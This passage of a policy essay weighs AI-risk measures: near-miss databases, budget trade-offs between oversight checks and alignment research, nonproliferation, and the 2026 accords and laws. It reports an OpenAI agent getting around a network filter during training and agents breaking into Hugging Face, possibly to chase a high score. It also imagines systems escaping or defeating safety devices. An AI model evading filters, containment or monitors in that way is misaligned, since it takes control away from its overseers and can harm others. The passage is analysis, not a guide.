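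In *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, Kasirzadeh (2025) argues for making such measures central to AI safety. She points out that aviation, nuclear power, medicine and computer security all rely on redundancy, continuous monitoring, and rules that change as evidence accumulates. She proposes a confidential database of AI near misses, like aviation's, and independent bodies to audit models and check companies' claims. She and Balint Gyevnar reviewed 383 papers on AI safety published up to November 2023. Very few dealt explicitly with extinction, and about two thirds proposed or tested a practical remedy.

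Critics object that remedies for today's systems may not work on a superintelligence. Kasirzadeh replies that aircraft inspections also began simply and became strict over decades of learning from failures. This is a good argument for starting now, but it assumes that people could still improve AI inspections after the first serious loss of control.

Shared measures can also protect the other defences. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues give the example of the deadliest accident in aviation history, the 1977 collision of two airliners on a runway in Tenerife. A bomb at another airport had caused flights to be diverted to Tenerife, and the resulting congestion forced aircraft to taxi along the runway used for take-off. The bombing unintentionally disabled the precaution that would have prevented the collision. Similarly, a regional war unrelated to AI could make it harder for governments to cooperate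 on an AI emergency.

### A budget example

Suppose a government can afford either to build independent checks on warnings and commands, a shared measure, or to fund alignment research, but not both. The numbers in this example are invented.

Ordinary automation carries a 1% risk of catastrophe. AI adds a 10% risk if it is a new kind of hazard and no risk if it isn't. Let p now stand for the probability that AI is a new kind of hazard. The checks cut the ordinary risk by a fifth and the AI risk by a fiftieth, which is 0.2 percentage points in each case. Alignment research cuts the AI risk by a tenth, or one percentage point, and has no effect on the ordinary risk. The expected reductions, in percentage points, are

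checks: 0.2 + 0.2p

alignment research: p

The checks and the research reduce total risk equally when p is 25%. A government that put p at 10% would reduce its total risk by 0.22 points with the checks and by 0.10 points with the research. At 50%, the checks would reduce it by 0.30 points and the research by 0.50. The break-even value of p is very sensitive to the assumptions.

| Change to the example | Alignment research is better when p is above |
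|---|---|
| **No change** | 25% |
| **The AI risk is 20%, not 10%** | 12.5% |
| **The AI risk is 5%, not 10%** | 50% |
| **The checks cut the AI risk by a twentieth, not a fiftieth** | 40% |
| **Alignment research cuts the AI risk by a twentieth, not a tenth** | About 67% |
| **The ordinary risk is 2%, not 1%** | 50% |
| **The ordinary risk is 5%, not 1%** | Never |

The choice between funding checks and funding alignment research depends on more than whether AI is a new kind of hazard. Someone who is 60% sure that it is should still fund the checks if alignment research would cut the risk by only a twentieth. Someone who doubts that AI will ever have aims of its own might still expect it to make nuclear warnings less reliable, which would raise the ordinary risk and be a reason to spend more on checks.

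The example also treats every catastrophe as equally bad. If a government considered an AI catastrophe twice as bad as the others, perhaps because humanity would be less likely to recover, the break-even point would fall to 12.5%, just as it would if the AI risk doubled.

A real government could also divide the money. The first grants usually go to the most promising projects, so half a budget often achieves more than half the benefit. Suppose p is 40% and half the money would buy 70% of the benefit of either programme. Spending everything on alignment research would reduce the risk by 0.40 points and spending everything on checks by 0.28, but dividing the money equally would reduce it by about 0.48. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues give the same reason for spreading a large enough budget across prevention, response and resilience.

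Finding out whether AI is a new kind of hazard would also be valuable. When p is 25%, either programme reduces the risk by 0.25 points. If the government learned the answer before spending the money, it would choose alignment research for a new kind of hazard and checks otherwise. The expected reduction would then rise to 0.40 points. Narayanan and Kapoor, who think that probabilities of AI catastrophe have no sound basis, would reject the calculation but agree with the conclusion. They want governments to make reducing uncertainty a policy goal, by monitoring how people use AI and by funding joint studies between researchers who disagree.

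### Concentrating or spreading control

Dividing a budget between sources of risk doesn't help when a safeguard against one increases the risk from another. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nonproliferation, which means limiting who can obtain powerful AI, has this problem. To limit access, governments could require licences to build powerful AI, restrict exports of the necessary chips, or ban companies from releasing model weights for anyone to download.

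Having only a few developers looks attractive, and perhaps necessary, to people who fear a superintelligence, because a government can watch a handful more easily than thousands. If each developer had an independent 1% chance per year of losing control of a dangerous system, the chance that at least one would lose control would be about 5% a year with five developers and 63% with 100.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that governments could not enforce the limits for long. Many organisations already know how to build capable models, and the cost of matching any given model keeps falling, so enforcement would have to grow more intrusive. Concentration would also create single points of failure. In the 2000s, computer worms spread widely because so many people used Microsoft Windows, and a flaw in one dominant AI model could likewise affect every product built on it. If only a few companies had the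 most capable models, only their own researchers could study those models closely.

In "AI as Normal Technology," Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience, the ability to limit harm and recover from shocks. Most of the measures they list would help whatever AI turns out to be, including early-warning systems, protection for whistleblowers, more technical expertise in government, and support for a free press. But they concede that others, such as encouraging open model releases and having several regulators instead of one, could make a superintelligence harder to control. They would pursue these cautiously and change course if AI developed differently than they expect.

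A government that split up its regulators could merge them again, but it could not recall a model that people had already downloaded. The advice to stay ready to change course therefore supports caution about open releases more than Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge.

They also object to nonproliferation on moral grounds. They think a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom based on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Their opponents could answer that leaving AI unrestricted also rests on a controversial belief, that AI is safe enough, and exposes people who reject that belief to the consequences.

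The disagreement depends largely on how far the harm from one failure could spread. Having many different models is safer if a faulty model harms only its own users, because the others are unlikely to share the fault. But if one misaligned system could harm everyone, each additional developer adds another chance of disaster. The same question applies to misuse, since a stolen or freely available model could help both attackers and defenders.

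*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports an MIT survey in which 272 experts chose the three AI risks that concerned them most over five years. The most common choice was weapons and cyberattacks (26.8% of experts), followed by the centralisation of power (23.5%). Restricting access to AI might reduce the danger from weapons, but it would also centralise power.

### What each reason for hope recommends

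In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne describe four possible reasons to expect humanity to survive advanced AI and argue that each calls for different action.

| Reason for hope | What could go wrong | What it recommends |
|---|---|---|
| **Technical plateau: nobody can build extremely powerful AI** | Progress so far suggests that somebody will | Work on less dramatic harms, such as misinformation |
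| **Cultural plateau: humanity bans it** | Every country and company gains by continuing | Use accidents to win support for a ban |
| **Alignment: its goals don't lead it to destroy humanity** | It may compete with people for resources and control | Fund alignment research and treat AI systems well |
| **Oversight: people detect and disable dangerous systems** | Small risks of failure add up over centuries | Prevent accidents and improve monitoring |

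Some of these recommendations conflict. Cappelen and colleagues imagine that in 2030 a safety device stops an AI system from destroying a small city. Because the city survives, nobody bans further research, and in 2040 a more powerful system gets past the device and destroys humanity. In this story, preventing the smaller disaster removed the best chance of a ban. People counting on a ban might therefore prefer to make companies pay for accidents afterwards rather than require licences that would prevent some of them.

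This argument is disturbing, but it doesn't show that anyone should let a city burn. Cappelen and colleagues say the harm from an accident may well outweigh its value as a warning. An accident also may not lead to a ban. The Hindenburg disaster helped end airship travel, but cars remain legal even though road crashes kill more than a million people a year. People are also less likely to support a ban if they think a small repair would have prevented the accident. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI improved its monitoring, and the US government chose a voluntary accord. A well-publicised near miss could provide some of the same warning without the deaths, which is another reason to require incident reports.

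Alignment and oversight can also conflict. Cappelen and colleagues suggest that AI systems might coexist peacefully with people who treated them as partners and gave them rights. But an operator who can switch a system off at any time is hardly treating it as a partner, and one who gave up that power would have little protection if the system turned out to be hostile.

They also use the four stories to estimate the danger. If each story had a 50% chance of coming true after the earlier ones had failed, there would be a 6.25% chance that all four would fail. At 10% each, the chance would be 66%, and at 90% each, it would be one in 10,000. These figures cover thousands of years and include near-extinction and a permanent loss of human autonomy as well as extinction. The probabilities behind them are disputed, but the comparison is still useful, because someone who considers the danger negligible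 should be able to say which story they are relying on and whether the policies they support would help it come true.

A policy can be worth pursuing even if it is unlikely to prevent disaster. Suppose the chances of success are 10% for a technical plateau, 20% for a ban, 50% for alignment and 40% for oversight. The chance that all four fail and disaster follows is then 21.6%. Raising the chance of a ban by ten points would lower this to 18.9%, while the same increase for alignment would lower it to about 17.3%. Alignment is the better investment if both improvements cost the same, but a ban would be better if it cost half as much.

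### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Money spent on one risk can't be spent on another, and some critics think the same is true of attention. Price quotes a 2023 *Nature* editorial that told people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI poses risks today. Kasirzadeh warns that focusing on extinction can crowd out other research and make practical lawmakers suspicious of the whole subject.

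Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this on the public in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in total, mostly in the United States and some in Britain. Some participants read five news headlines and opening paragraphs about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about its immediate harms, such as bias and misinformation, or about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. All participants then rated the possible effects of AI.

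The headlines about existential risk made participants more likely to think AI could cause an existential disaster, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale in two of the experiments. The headlines did not consistently reduce their worry about immediate harms, which participants considered more likely than existential ones whatever they had read.

One result gives the critics some support. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses tested, the difference fell just short of the usual standard of statistical significance. The third experiment was larger and found no significant change.

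The experiments measured opinions soon after people had read a few headlines, so they could not measure the effect of years of news coverage, or how governments and foundations spend money. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), which reviews the evidence, accepts that the findings count against a simple distraction effect in individuals, but considers the effect on funding, expertise and regulators' attention an open question. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible.

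Readers can worry about two dangers at once, so the experiments give no reason to stop discussing extinction in public. But a ministry can't spend the same money on both dangers, and the experiments don't resolve how it should divide its budget.

### What the measures of 2026 address

Training pauses target dangers inside AI companies. In September, OpenAI said it would pause training and tool use for its most capable models after one of its agents got around a network filter during training. It planned to resume training only when confident in additional safeguards. A pause gives engineers time to find a fault before they build a more capable system. It does not address misuse of models that are already public or faults in older warning systems.

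Later that month, six AI companies signed a White House accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies rather than regulating them. According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, the White House was considering whether to make the commitments binding.

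CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed on a timetable at a meeting on 3 December. By the end of the year, each is to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety, and announce how it will check that its models do not enter other computer systems in unexpected ways. By 31 January 2027, minimum standards for these controls are due, and the companies aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance.

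The checks on access address what happened at Hugging Face, whether the cause was a containment fault or the agents' pursuit of a high score. Outside auditors could be a broader safeguard, because they might also notice ignored alarms, missing monitors and pressure to release a product too early. But the companies choose and pay their auditors, and the companies' deadlines are promises rather than legal requirements.

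State laws are stricter in this respect. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents to the state, with fines for violations. Some of the incidents it covers are specific to AI, such as a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, imposes similar duties. Reporting would help people learn from near misses with various causes, but only if the developer notices the incident and classifies it correctly.

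The United States and China agreed in September to hold regular talks on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that the White House announced a channel for "SI incidents" and China's State Council announced one for "AI incidents". On 10 November, before a further meeting in Shenzhen, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) also quotes him as saying the talks should prevent misunderstandings between the two countries' systems.

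Of the measures taken in 2026, the US-China channel comes closest to one that helps whatever the source of the risk. If an AI agent escaped from an American company and attacked a Chinese power station, a quick explanation could keep Beijing from treating it as an act of war. The same would be true if a programming error or a criminal caused the attack. But the channel would work only if American officials knew about the escape in time and Chinese officials believed them. OpenAI didn't discover that its own agents were responsible for the Hugging Face break-in until a week after it ended.
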